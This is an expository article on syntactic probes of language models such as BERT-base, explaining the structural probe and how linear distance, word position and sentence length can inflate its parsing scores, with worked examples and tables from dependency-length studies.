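# Word position, sentence length and linear distance as confounds in syntactic probes of language models

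## Syntax trees, and what a structural probe reads from a language model

A syntactic probe is a small model trained to recover a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of which word attaches to which, from the internal vectors of a language model. Researchers use such probes to test whether a model trained only to predict words also represents grammar. The best known is the structural probe. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained it on vectors from the English language model BERT-base, and it recovered 79.8% of the edges in the trees of their test sentences. The chain baseline, which links each word to the next and needs no language model, recovered 48.9% of the same edges. Words that are close in the tree tend to be close in the sentence, so a probe can score well above chance by picking up word order. The problem is to determine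 how much of the probe's success remains after accounting for word order.

### Word vectors and layers

A language model represents each word of its input as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base). The model first cuts the text into tokens, some of which are pieces of words. Probing studies usually average the vectors of a word's pieces to get one vector per word. At the start, a token's vector depends on the token alone. BERT-base then adds a second learned vector, which depends only on the token's position in the text, and passes the sum through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a running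 vector for each token that every component of the network reads from and adds to.

After the first layer the vectors are contextual, so the vector for "keys" in a sentence about a cabinet differs from the vector for "keys" in a sentence about a piano. Attention in BERT covers the whole sentence, while in GPT-type models it covers only the current token and those before it, so a word's vector cannot contain information about later words. Researchers train a separate probe on each layer's vectors, and the 79.8% comes from the seventh layer of BERT-base.

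BERT includes a position vector in its input, so its vectors carry word order whether or not training adds any grammar. Some other models, such as GPT-J-6B, supply position inside the attention operation instead.

### The tree of one sentence

In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. Informally, the head is the main word of a phrase (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021, *Universal Dependencies*). That paper sets out the linguistic theory behind Universal Dependencies, an annotation framework and collection of parsed corpora that covered more than 100 languages at the time. Most recent probing work takes its trees from Universal Dependencies.

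The example throughout is "The keys to the cabinet are big", which Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) give in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* as a fairly simple sentence of a kind that structural probes tend to parse wrongly. Under Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, function words attach to the content word they belong with, so the first "the" attaches to "keys" and the second to "cabinet". Under Universal Dependencies' *cop*, when the verb "be" links a subject to an adjective that describes it, the adjective is the root and the subject and verb attach to it, so "keys" and "are" attach to "big". Under Universal Dependencies' *case*, a preposition attaches to the noun it introduces, so "to" attaches to "cabinet". "Cabinet" attaches to "keys", the noun it modifies.

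| Word position | Word | Head | Linear distance to head | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | keys | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | keys | big | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | to | cabinet | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | the | cabinet | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | cabinet | keys | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | are | big | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | big | none (root) | – | 0 |

Word position is a word's place in the sentence, counted from the left. Linear distance is the difference between two words' positions, so adjacent words are at distance 1. (The term is unrelated to the linear maps discussed below.) Tree distance, which many papers call syntactic distance, is the number of edges on the path between two words in the tree. Tree depth is the number of edges between a word and the root. A sentence's depth is the depth of its deepest word, which is 3 here.

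Linear distance and tree distance can differ sharply. "Keys" and "big" are five positions apart, yet a single edge joins them. "Cabinet" and "are" are neighbours in the sentence, but the path between them in the tree has three edges and passes through "keys" and "big". Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun between a subject and its verb that could be mistaken for the subject. The chain baseline links "cabinet" to "are" and misses keys–big. It still gets three of the six edges right, because the–keys, the–cabinet and are–big join neighbours.

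The tree depends partly on convention. Hewitt and Manning measured their probe against an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies, in which the preposition links the two nouns, so "to" attaches to "keys" and "cabinet" attaches to "to". The tree distance between "keys" and "cabinet" is then 2 instead of 1. If the other edges stay the same, the chain baseline recovers four edges of the example instead of three, because "keys" and "to" are adjacent. Scores from studies that use different schemes are therefore not directly comparable, even when the metric has the same name.

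### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning trained their probe to predict the tree distance between every pair of words in a sentence, rather than the edges themselves. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that each undirected tree corresponds to exactly one set of distances, so predicting distances instead of edges loses no information. Two words share an edge if and only if their distance is 1, and the distance between any two words is the number of edges on the path between them.

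Let hᵢ be the vector of the i-th word at some layer. The probe is a matrix B, a linear map that takes each vector into a new space. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their mapped vectors:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning adopted the square because it worked better in practice. According to Hall Maudslay and colleagues, Coenen and colleagues later supplied a theoretical motivation from the geometry of trees, which the example sentence can illustrate. Suppose "big" is at the origin and each edge of the tree is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Each word's position is the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. "Keys" is then one step from the origin, "cabinet" is at that step plus a second, perpendicular one, and "are" is one step from the origin in a third direction. The difference between "cabinet" and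 "are" consists of three perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras its squared length is 3, which is their tree distance. The squared length of the vector for "cabinet" is 2, which is its depth.

Ordinary straight-line distances cannot match these tree distances. "To", "the" and "keys" are each one edge from "cabinet" and two edges from one another. For straight-line distances to match, each pair of these words would have to lie on opposite sides of "cabinet", which is impossible for three points.

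Training looks for the matrix B that makes predicted and true distances agree as closely as possible over a corpus of parsed sentences. It minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the tree distance between two words of sentence s and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. A sentence of n words has n² ordered pairs (counting each word with itself). Without the division, a sentence of 40 words would contribute 1,600 terms to the sum and the example sentence only 49, and the long sentences would dominate the result. Dividing by the squared length corrects for the number of pairs. It does nothing to the distances themselves.

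A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree. It has its own matrix B and uses the squared length of one mapped vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², instead of the distance between two words. Training brings this squared length as close as possible to the word's tree depth. The sum for each sentence has one term per word, so it is divided by |s| rather than |s|². The distance probe can show that "keys" and "cabinet" share an edge, but not the edge's direction. Their depths, 1 and 2, show that "cabinet" is the dependent.

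Training changes only B and leaves the language model fixed. Hewitt and Manning used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text. They kept the probe simple because a sufficiently flexible model with enough training data could learn to parse from almost any informative input, and we would learn little about the vectors from its success. They also varied the number of dimensions in the new space and found no further gain in parsing accuracy beyond 64 or 128. A 64-dimensional probe on BERT-base has about 49,000 adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards but enough to pick out whichever feature of the vectors best predicts the distances it trains on.

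Predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so one cannot recover the tree by looking for pairs at distance 1. The last step is to compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. One way to build it is to go through the word pairs from closest to farthest, adding an edge whenever it joins two parts of the sentence that are still separate. The procedure stops when all the words are connected, which takes six edges in a seven-word sentence. It would produce a tree even from random distances, so any evidence of syntax has to come from how well the tree matches the true one.

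### Scoring the match

The usual measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the share of true tree edges that the predicted tree contains. Vigneaux and colleagues pool the edges of all sentences before computing this share, so every edge counts equally. They also compute the share for one grammatical relation at a time, such as the one between a subject and its predicate, and call this the undirected attachment score by label (UASL).

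UUAS measures only whether edges are recovered, while distance Spearman covers all pairs of words. For each word, it ranks the other words in the sentence by true and by predicted tree distance, then computes the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Hewitt and Manning averaged these correlations over all sentences of a given length, and then over the lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that each length has equal weight. Depth Spearman, which they call norm Spearman, is the corresponding correlation between true and predicted depths within a sentence. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

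The choice between these measures can change which method scores higher. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the same kind of matrix B but trained it as a conventional parser, with a loss that compares whole trees and ignores the exact distances between words that share no edge. On vectors from multilingual BERT, the parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had the higher distance Spearman in all nine. They attribute this to each method doing best on the measure closest to its training. They tentatively prefer UUAS, which most of the evidence on word order also uses.

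### Confounded scores

Researchers still use the 2019 probing method with few changes. Diego-Simón and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and a larger version of BERT. In *Derivational Probing* (2025), Someya, Yoshida and colleagues built on it to track how trees form across BERT's layers, and found that small structures appear in the lower layers and combine into larger ones higher up. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Vigneaux and colleagues compared five models and obtained the best trees from BERT-base, about three UUAS points ahead of the far larger GPT-J-6B. A weakness in the original measurement therefore also affects current results, unless the later study has addressed it.

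Structural probes are vulnerable to confounds, which are properties that correlate with the one a researcher is probing for and could produce the probe's score by themselves. The probe must also be able to extract the confound from the vectors. Linear distance is the obvious candidate for the distance probe, and word position and sentence length are candidates for the depth probe. Chen and Chin tested whether the vectors reflect grammatical distinctions that tree distance leaves out. They controlled for tree distance by comparing word pairs for which it stays the same across sentence types, so it could not explain any differences they found in the probe's output.

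A confounded score can look normal. Suppose a probe on the example sentence gets every distance roughly right but places the neighbouring words "cabinet" and "are" very close together. The spanning tree will then contain cabinet–are. That edge already connects the two halves of the sentence, so the tree leaves out keys–big, the longest true edge, which links the adjective to its subject. Five of the six edges are still correct, which gives a UUAS of 83%, above BERT-base's average.

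Diego-Simón and colleagues object that most evaluations report only aggregate scores over large collections of natural text, which leaves open whether a probe has found abstract syntax or a heuristic that usually gives the same answer. If the score came from word order, the edges the probe gets right would mostly join neighbouring words, and the probe would do nearly as well on vectors that carry word order but no learned grammar. It would also fail on sentences built so that the nearest noun is the wrong one. Lower accuracy on long edges would be consistent with reliance on word order too, but it is weaker evidence. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that people also have more difficulty with a dependency the farther apart its two words are, and a model could represent syntax imperfectly in the same way.

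## Linear distance and tree distance

Most dependencies are short, measured by the linear distance between their two words, and the usual explanation is that people have difficulty with long ones. According to the dependency length minimisation hypothesis, speakers choose word orders that keep words close to their heads, and grammars rarely force them to do otherwise. Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015), in *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages*, trace the preference to memory. A listener who has heard "the keys" must remember the phrase until "big" arrives, which is harder when the wait is longer. *Syntactic Complexity Phenomena Are Better Explained Without Empty Elements Mediating Long‐Distance Dependencies* cites supporting evidence from English reading times and from brain activity in people listening to stories.

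If most edges are short, linear distance carries information about the tree, and a probe can use it. The amount of information depends on how much shorter the edges are than they would be by chance.

### Dependency lengths against chance

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu (2013), in *The risks of mixing dependency lengths from sequences of different length*, give the simplest benchmark. Suppose the words of an n-word sentence come in random order, so that the two ends of an edge are equally likely to occupy any two positions. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and n − d of them are at distance d. The probability that an edge has length d is therefore

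p(d) = 2(n − d) / (n(n − 1))

and the average length is (n + 1)/3. In a sentence of 20 words, an edge would be 7 words long on average. Setting d = 1 gives 2/n, so only one edge in ten would join neighbours.

Edges in real sentences are much shorter than the benchmark. Futrell and colleagues measured edge lengths in parsed corpora of 37 languages from 10 families. In 12-word English sentences, the lengths of the 11 edges add up to 20.7 on average, so the average edge is about 1.9 words long, compared with a benchmark of 4.3.

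Their own baseline is stricter than the benchmark. They compared each sentence with 100 random projective reorderings of the same tree, in which no two edges cross when drawn as arcs above the words. The procedure puts the root and its dependents in random order, then does the same for each dependent, so each word stays together with everything below it in the tree. In *Linear-time calculation of the expected sum of edge lengths*, Ferrer-i-Cancho (2021) describes projectivity as a constraint that real sentences often satisfy.

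For 12-word English sentences, the projective reorderings have an average total dependency length of 28.4, compared with 47.7 for unrestricted random order (11 edges at 4.33 each). Real sentences are 27 words below the unrestricted total. Keeping phrases together accounts for about 19 of those 27, and the order of words and phrases within that limit accounts for the other 8. Linear distance would therefore be informative about the tree even if speakers had no preference for short dependencies, as long as phrases stayed together. However, the two effects may share a cause. Futrell and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Ferrer-i-Cancho that crossings are rare because orders with short dependencies produce few of them.

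Fixed word order could explain part of the remaining effect, since English subjects, for example, nearly always precede their verbs. Futrell and colleagues tested this with a second baseline, which uses a random order for the types of relation and keeps it throughout the sentence. Real dependencies were still shorter in every language, and the difference was statistically significant in all but Telugu, for which the corpus was small and had no long sentences.

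Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2022), in *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances*, fitted several mathematical models to the distribution of edge lengths in parallel texts in 20 languages. When they pooled sentences of all lengths, the best model in every language had probability falling quickly up to a break-point and more slowly after it. In the most common version, p(d) is proportional to (1 − q₁)^(d−1) up to the break-point and to (1 − q₂)^(d−1) beyond it, and the two curves meet at the break-point. Under Universal Dependencies, the break-point averages 5 words, q₁ averages 0.52 and q₂ averages 0.24. Each extra word of distance roughly halves the probability of an edge at first, and later reduces it by about a quarter. Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho suggest that listeners process words in chunks of four or five and that the longer edges connect the chunks, though they do not rule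 out other explanations.

With these averages, the model predicts that roughly 49% of edges join neighbouring words. The chain baseline has the same UUAS, because it links every pair of neighbouring words and no others. This is close to the 48.9% that Hewitt and Manning report for the chain on English newspaper text, but the agreement is partly luck, since the languages and the annotation differ.

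### From edges to all pairs of words

The distance probe trains on every pair of words, and most pairs do not share an edge. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs but only 19 edges. Short edges still constrain the tree distances of the other pairs, because the linear distance between two words cannot exceed the total length of the edges on the path between them. If no edge in a sentence spans more than 4 positions, two words 12 positions apart must be at least 3 edges apart in the tree.

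The constraint works in only one direction. Neighbouring words can be far apart in the tree, because the path between them can pass through words elsewhere in the sentence. In the example sentence, "cabinet" and "are" are adjacent, but the path between them has edges of length 3, 5 and 1, a total of nine words. Such cases are too rare across a whole corpus to remove the correlation, and the chain reaches a distance Spearman of 0.58 in Hewitt and Manning's test.

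The correlation between linear distance and tree distance can be very weak in a single sentence. The table shows the average tree distance between words in the example at each linear distance, first under Universal Dependencies and then under Stanford Dependencies, where "to" attaches to "keys" and "cabinet" attaches to "to".

| Linear distance | Word pairs | Mean tree distance, Universal Dependencies | Mean tree distance, Stanford Dependencies |
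|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under both schemes, the average tree distance rises up to a linear distance of 3 and then falls. The subject is near the start of the sentence and the root is at the end, so some of the words farthest apart in the sentence, such as "keys" and "big", are close in the tree. Over all 21 pairs, the Pearson correlation between linear distance and tree distance under Universal Dependencies is only 0.14. A probe that used only linear distance would do badly on this sentence but could still do well on a corpus.

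### The annotation scheme changes the size of the confound

The chain recovers three of the example's six edges under Universal Dependencies and four under Stanford Dependencies, so its UUAS rises from 50% to 67%. Both trees connect "to" and "cabinet", in opposite directions, but UUAS ignores direction, so only one edge differs for scoring. Universal Dependencies connects the phrase to the rest of the sentence by keys–cabinet, which has length 3, while Stanford Dependencies uses keys–to, which has length 1. The average edge length therefore falls from 2.17 to 1.83, compared with a random benchmark of 2.67 for seven words.

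The correlation over all pairs instead falls from 0.14 to 0.10. Moving that one edge changes 12 of the 21 tree distances, each by 1. "Keys" and "to" get closer, but "cabinet" and "are", which are neighbours in the sentence, are now four edges apart instead of three. The same change of scheme can therefore strengthen the confound for UUAS and weaken it for a measure based on all pairs.

Prepositions are common enough for this to affect scores on a corpus. Vigneaux and colleagues report 47,332 edges in the test portion of the Penn Treebank, of which 5,376 (11%) connect a preposition to the word its phrase modifies. Universal Dependencies would connect that word to the noun instead. Many of these edges join adjacent words, such as keys–to, so moving them to the noun could by itself lower the chain's score by several percentage points, and by 11 at most.

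Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho compared Universal Dependencies with SUD, a variant in which function words such as prepositions are heads, by fitting their models to the same texts annotated under each scheme. Edges were shorter under SUD. The average q₁ rose from 0.52 to 0.61, and the break-point fell from about 5 words to between 4 and 5. By the same rough calculation as before, the share of edges that join neighbours rises from 49% to about 56%, so a chain baseline would score about seven points higher under SUD.

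Hewitt and Manning call the attachment of prepositions "somewhat arbitrary" and give this as one reason to predict distances instead of heads. A model's vectors could differ from the annotations on such points and still encode roughly the same overall structure. These differences may lower distance Spearman only slightly, since a distance that is off by 1 need not change the ranking much. They can lower UUAS more, because it counts keys–to as wrong if the annotators chose keys–cabinet.

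### Short relations dominate the average

Dependency lengths also differ greatly between grammatical relations. Vigneaux and colleagues computed the 90th percentile of linear distance for each relation in the Penn Treebank. The table lists some of these values with each relation's share of the test edges, calculated from their counts.

| Relation | Example | 90th-percentile linear distance | Share of test edges |
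|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | give – up | 1 | 0.3% |
| Adjectival modifier | big – keys | 2 | 7.4% |
| Determiner | the – keys | 3 | 9.6% |
| Object of a preposition | to – cabinet | 4 | 11.2% |
| Direct object | lost – keys | 4 | 4.6% |
| Subject | keys – big | 7 | 8.4% |
| Coordinated words | keys – locks | 13 | 2.9% |
| Clause as complement | says – works ("says it works") | 17 | 2.1% |
| Adverbial clause | left – rained ("left because it rained") | 17 | 0.8% |

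Particles almost always stand next to their verb, so a probe can attach them without any grammar. To attach an adverbial clause, it has to connect two verbs that may be separated by a dozen or more words, including other verbs that are closer candidates. UUAS counts every edge equally, and the easier kind is far more frequent. Relations with a 90th percentile distance of 4 or less make up 59% of the test edges. The three relations with a 90th percentile of 17 (the two in the table and parataxis, which links clauses placed side by side) make up 3%. A probe that missed every edge in those three relations would lose only about 3 points of UUAS.

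This imbalance affects any score that pools edges. UUAS equals the average of the scores for the separate relations, weighted by their number of edges, so determiners have twelve times the weight of adverbial clauses. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy falls as linear distance grows, so the pooled score describes the easy edges best. Scoring each relation separately with UASL removes the imbalance between relations but not the imbalance within them. Vigneaux and colleagues note that the median length of a relation is generally below its mean, so a relation typically has many short edges and a few long ones. The score for subjects, for instance, still mostly reflects accuracy on subjects near their verbs.

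### Languages and sentence lengths

Languages differ considerably in how strongly they favour short dependencies. For 12-word sentences, Futrell and colleagues report total dependency lengths from 16.4 in Arabic to 26.5 in Latin, while their projective random baselines all lie between 26.0 and 29.2.

| Language | Observed total length | Projective random baseline | Observed length per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
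| Arabic | 16.4 | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Indonesian | 17.3 | 26.9 | 1.6 |
| Italian | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| English | 20.7 | 28.4 | 1.9 |
| Turkish | 23.7 | 26.8 | 2.2 |
| German | 24.0 | 26.6 | 2.2 |
| Latin | 26.5 | 28.2 | 2.4 |

Latin sentences have barely shorter total dependency lengths than random reorderings of the same trees, although the Latin corpus includes a good deal of poetry. Futrell and colleagues also found less minimisation of dependency length in languages that put heads after their dependents, such as Turkish, Japanese and Korean. They suggest that case endings, which such languages often have, make distant dependents easier to identify and so give speakers more freedom in word order.

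A chain baseline would probably score lower in Latin or Turkish than in Italian, because languages with longer edges usually have fewer edges between neighbouring words. This ranking may not hold for the correlation over all pairs of words, which depends only loosely on edge lengths. In the example sentence, shortening an edge reduced the correlation.

Sentence length complicates comparisons of dependency length between corpora. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu point out that under random word order, a corpus's average dependency length depends entirely on its sentence lengths, so a corpus of long sentences has longer dependencies even if speakers order words no differently. In real Basque, Catalan and Spanish sentences, they found that average dependency length grows more slowly than sentence length, whereas under random order it grows in proportion to n + 1, where n is the number of words in the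 sentence. They recommend comparing sentences of the same length.

In very short sentences the tendency can disappear. According to *The expected sum of edge lengths in planar linearizations of trees* (2022), it can even reverse, so that dependencies are longer than expected by chance. Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho found that random order was the best of their models for four-word sentences in Czech, French and Spanish. Hewitt and Manning's distance Spearman excludes sentences shorter than five words, but UUAS as usually computed includes them.

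## Word position, sentence length and tree depth

The depth probe predicts the number of edges between a word and the root of the tree. Word position and sentence length could help it do so without any parsing, because later words in an English sentence tend to be deeper in the tree and longer sentences usually have deeper trees. The two need different controls because position varies within a sentence, while length varies only between sentences. Word identity predicts depth better than position does.

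### Position within a sentence

English is largely right-branching: subordinate phrases and clauses tend to follow the word they attach to. In "Mary said Tom hoped they won", "hoped" attaches to "said" and "won" attaches to "hoped", so each new clause is one level deeper. The depths of the six words are 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and 2, and their Spearman correlation with position is 0.68. The root, "said", is the second word because English subjects come before their verbs.

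The correlation between a word's position and its tree depth varies a great deal between sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", it is −0.46 because the root comes last and the deepest words are in the middle.

Hewitt and Manning tested how well word position alone predicts tree depth with a chain baseline, which makes the first word the root and places each later word one edge deeper. On the Penn Treebank test sentences, the baseline's depths had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the true depths, and it found the root in 2.9% of sentences. A probe on the seventh layer of BERT-base reached a correlation of 0.87 and found the root in 88.0%.

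The chain may understate how well position can predict depth, because it only allows depth to increase from left to right. A probe trained on BERT's position vectors could learn a depth curve that starts high, drops at the second or third word and then climbs, which would fit English better. But it would probably still miss most roots, because it would have to choose them by position alone. Newspaper subjects range from one word to a dozen or more, so the main verb has no fixed place.

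### Word identity as a predictor of depth

Hewitt and Manning also trained the depth probe on context-free word vectors from the input layer of ELMo, an English language model. This layer builds each word's vector from its spelling alone, so the vector contains no information about neighbouring words or the word's position in the sentence.

| Input to the depth probe | Depth Spearman | Root accuracy |
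|---|---|---|
| Position only (chain, no training) | 0.27 | 2.9% |
| Word identity only (ELMo input vectors) | 0.56 | 54.3% |
| BERT-base, seventh layer | 0.87 | 88.0% |

Word identity predicts depth because words of the same class tend to have similar places in the tree. A determiner attaches to a noun, which usually attaches to something else, so determiners are rarely less than two edges from the root. The root is often a verb. Suppose a probe assigned a depth of 0 to verbs, 2 to nouns and 3 to everything else. It would misidentify "are" as the root of the example sentence, where the true root is an adjective, but its depth Spearman would still be 0.40.

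The comparison slightly favours word identity, since the chain is a fixed rule and the word vectors had a trained probe, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in root accuracy. For distances, the same word vectors instead recover far fewer edges than the chain, so a baseline that is hard to beat for one probe can be easy to beat for the other. For depth, the gain to be explained is from 0.56 to 0.87, and Hewitt and Manning's untrained-network baseline, which adds context to the same word vectors, already achieves more than half of it.

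Word class is itself grammatical information, so whether it counts as a confound depends on the claim being tested. The structural probe is supposed to recover the tree of a particular sentence, but a word's usual depth is a fact about the vocabulary. In "The man who left laughed" the root is "laughed", and in "The man who laughed left" it is "left". The two sentences contain the same words, so a probe on context-free vectors must choose the same root for both and gets at most one right.

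A model's later layers may contain less of this information. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from the vectors at each layer. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. The seventh of BERT-base's twelve layers is also near the middle. However, a depth probe would need only the word's class, which could remain easy to decode in layers where the exact word is not.

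### Sentence length and the pooling problem

A tree with n words has a depth between 1, if every other word attaches directly to the root, and n − 1, if the words form a single chain. Longer sentences can therefore have deeper trees, and they tend to. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) found Pearson correlations of 0.68 to 0.85 between sentence length and tree depth in six Latin corpora, so length accounted for between 46% and 72% of the variance in depth. The correlation was strongest in a set of medieval inventories from Marseille, which average about 7 words per sentence, and weakest in a corpus that averages 27. Short sentences have fewer possible tree shapes, so their depth is easier to predict from their length. The figures may differ for English, but the limit of n − 1 applies to every language.

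Pooling words from sentences of different lengths can therefore produce a correlation that is absent among sentences of any one length. The four invented sentences below form an example corpus.

| Sentence | Depths in word order | Mean position | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs chase cats | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Children like stories | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Very old dogs chase cats wearing hats | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.71 |
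| Quite small children like stories featuring dragons | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.71 |

In each sentence, the depths to the left of the verb mirror those to the right, so the correlation between position and depth is exactly zero. Across all 20 words, it is 0.22. This correlation comes entirely from the last two columns, because words in the long sentences have both higher positions and greater depths on average.

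Sentence length alone predicts depth even better. If a probe gives every word the mean depth for sentences of that length, which is 0.67 in the short sentences and 1.71 in the long ones, its predictions have a correlation of 0.47 with the true depths over the 20 words, but they don't distinguish between words in the same sentence. Tree distance also varies with sentence length. The mean distance between two words is 1.33 in the short sentences and 2.67 in the long ones, so a probe could improve its predictions by making all distances larger in longer sentences.

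A probe can lower its training loss by using length in this way, because the loss compares predicted depths and distances with their actual values. This is still true when each sentence's loss is divided by its number of words or pairs.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu warn that mixing sentences of different lengths can also distort findings about dependency lengths. Some studies found that the probability of a dependency falls exponentially with its length in sentences of the same length. Others found a power law, which falls more slowly, in corpora with mixed sentence lengths. A mixture of exponential curves can look like a power law, so mixing alone could produce the second pattern.

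### Comparing sentences of the same length

The standard remedy is to hold length constant. *Memory limitations are hidden in grammar* (2019) compared the dependency lengths of real trees with those of artificial trees that had the same number of words. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) found that the rhythm of spontaneous speech carries more information about syntax than that of planned speech. The difference remained when the comparison used sentences of exactly matching length, so length could not have been its only cause.

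Hewitt and Manning control for length in two steps. They first compute each correlation within a single sentence, where length is constant. If a probe doubles all its predicted depths in a long sentence, the ranking of the words stays the same, and so does the Spearman correlation for depth. A probe that used only length would give every word in a sentence the same depth, leaving no ranking to score. They then weight the 46 sentence lengths from 5 to 50 words equally, which prevents the most common lengths from dominating the result. They chose this range to exclude short, simple sentences and long ones that are rare in the test data.

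Equal weighting can give a few very short or very long sentences disproportionate influence on the score. In Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho's study of dependency distances, there were far fewer sentences at very low and very high lengths, and some lengths had only one. If a probing test set had only one sentence of a given length, that sentence would determine one forty-sixth of the final score, as much as all the sentences of the most common length together.

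UUAS and root accuracy also depend only on comparisons within a sentence, so a probe cannot raise them by scaling its predictions with length. They still depend on the mix of sentence lengths in the test set. For example, a corpus of short sentences gives a higher UUAS by chance. If predicted distances were random, any two words in an n-word sentence would be equally likely to share an edge, and the expected UUAS would be 2/n, which is 40% for 5 words and 4% for 50.

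Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu point out that even when sentences have exactly the same number of words, their trees can differ in how evenly their edges are distributed among the words. If one word has many dependents, they cannot all be next to it, so some of its edges have to be long.

### The TreeDepth task

A year before the structural probe, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) dealt with the length confound through their choice of sentences in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. They tested vectors that each represent a whole sentence. One of their ten tasks, TreeDepth, was to predict the depth of a sentence's constituency tree, which divides the sentence into phrases within phrases. These depths are therefore not comparable with those of dependency trees. The depths in the task ranged from 5 to 12, giving eight classes to choose from.

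Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, using 100,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Because tree depth normally rises with sentence length, they selected the sentences with what they call a structured sampling procedure, meant to keep a given depth from going with a particular length. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because it consists mostly of a list.

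A second task, SentLen, was to assign each sentence to one of six length ranges. The table gives accuracies on both tasks. The networks in the table all have the same architecture, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, and differ only in their training.

| Sentence representation | SentLen | TreeDepth |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Sentence length alone | 100% | 18.1% |
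| Average of context-free word vectors | 66.6% | 37.1% |
| Untrained network | 73.3% | 46.2% |
| Network trained to reproduce its input | 99.1% | 45.5% |
| Network trained to translate English into French | 80.1% | 51.7% |
| Network trained to write out parse trees | 93.3% | 63.8% |
| Estimated upper bound | 100% | 84.0% |

The second row checks the sampling with a linear classifier that received only the sentence's length. It did 0.2 points better than always guessing the most common depth, so length was almost useless for the task. The trained networks also rank differently in the two columns. The network that reproduced its input encoded length almost perfectly but had a lower TreeDepth score than the translation network.

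Removing the effect of sentence length did not remove the effect of the words. An average of word vectors, which contains no word order, was about twice as accurate as the length classifier. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vectors carry information about word classes, some of which are more common in certain structures. The untrained network scored nine points higher than the average, and training on translation added only 5.5 more. They note that the best score is probably an artefact, because the same parser produced both that network's training data and the test answers.

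### Reading length and position from vectors

A confound can affect a probe only if the vectors contain information about it. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight length ranges from their vectors. When the vectors came from recurrent networks trained to reproduce their input and had enough dimensions, accuracy was between 82% and 87%, compared with 20.1% for always guessing the most common range. Classifiers given simple averages of word vectors reached 45% to 65%, which surprised the researchers because an average does not record how many vectors went into it.

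Adi and colleagues first checked whether some words are typical of long sentences. They replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy fell only slightly. They attribute this to the average vector getting shorter as the sentence gets longer, because the numbers in different word vectors partly cancel out. If the word vectors were independent and centred on zero, with a mean squared length of v, the average of n of them would have an expected squared length of v/n, which is v/5 for a 5-word sentence and v/20 for a 20-word one.

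This matters for the depth probe, which uses squared vector lengths. The probe uses word vectors instead of sentence averages, but attention also computes weighted averages over words, so it could leave a similar trace of sentence length in each word's vector. Adi and colleagues did not test this.

Position is at least as easy to read from recent models. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had Llama-2-7B and other models summarise sentences, and saved the vectors at each step. They then used a small neural network to predict from these vectors how many tokens the model had produced. On the output of Llama-2-7B's second layer, the predictions explained 94% to 98% of the variance, depending on the prompt. This network was nonlinear, so a structural probe, which is linear, might recover less.

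In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) tested whether a model uses such information. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two random character strings of equal length, followed by a third, and recorded where the model predicted the third would end. They then replaced the vectors at the closing marks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings were shorter. The model now predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, so those vectors had determined its prediction.

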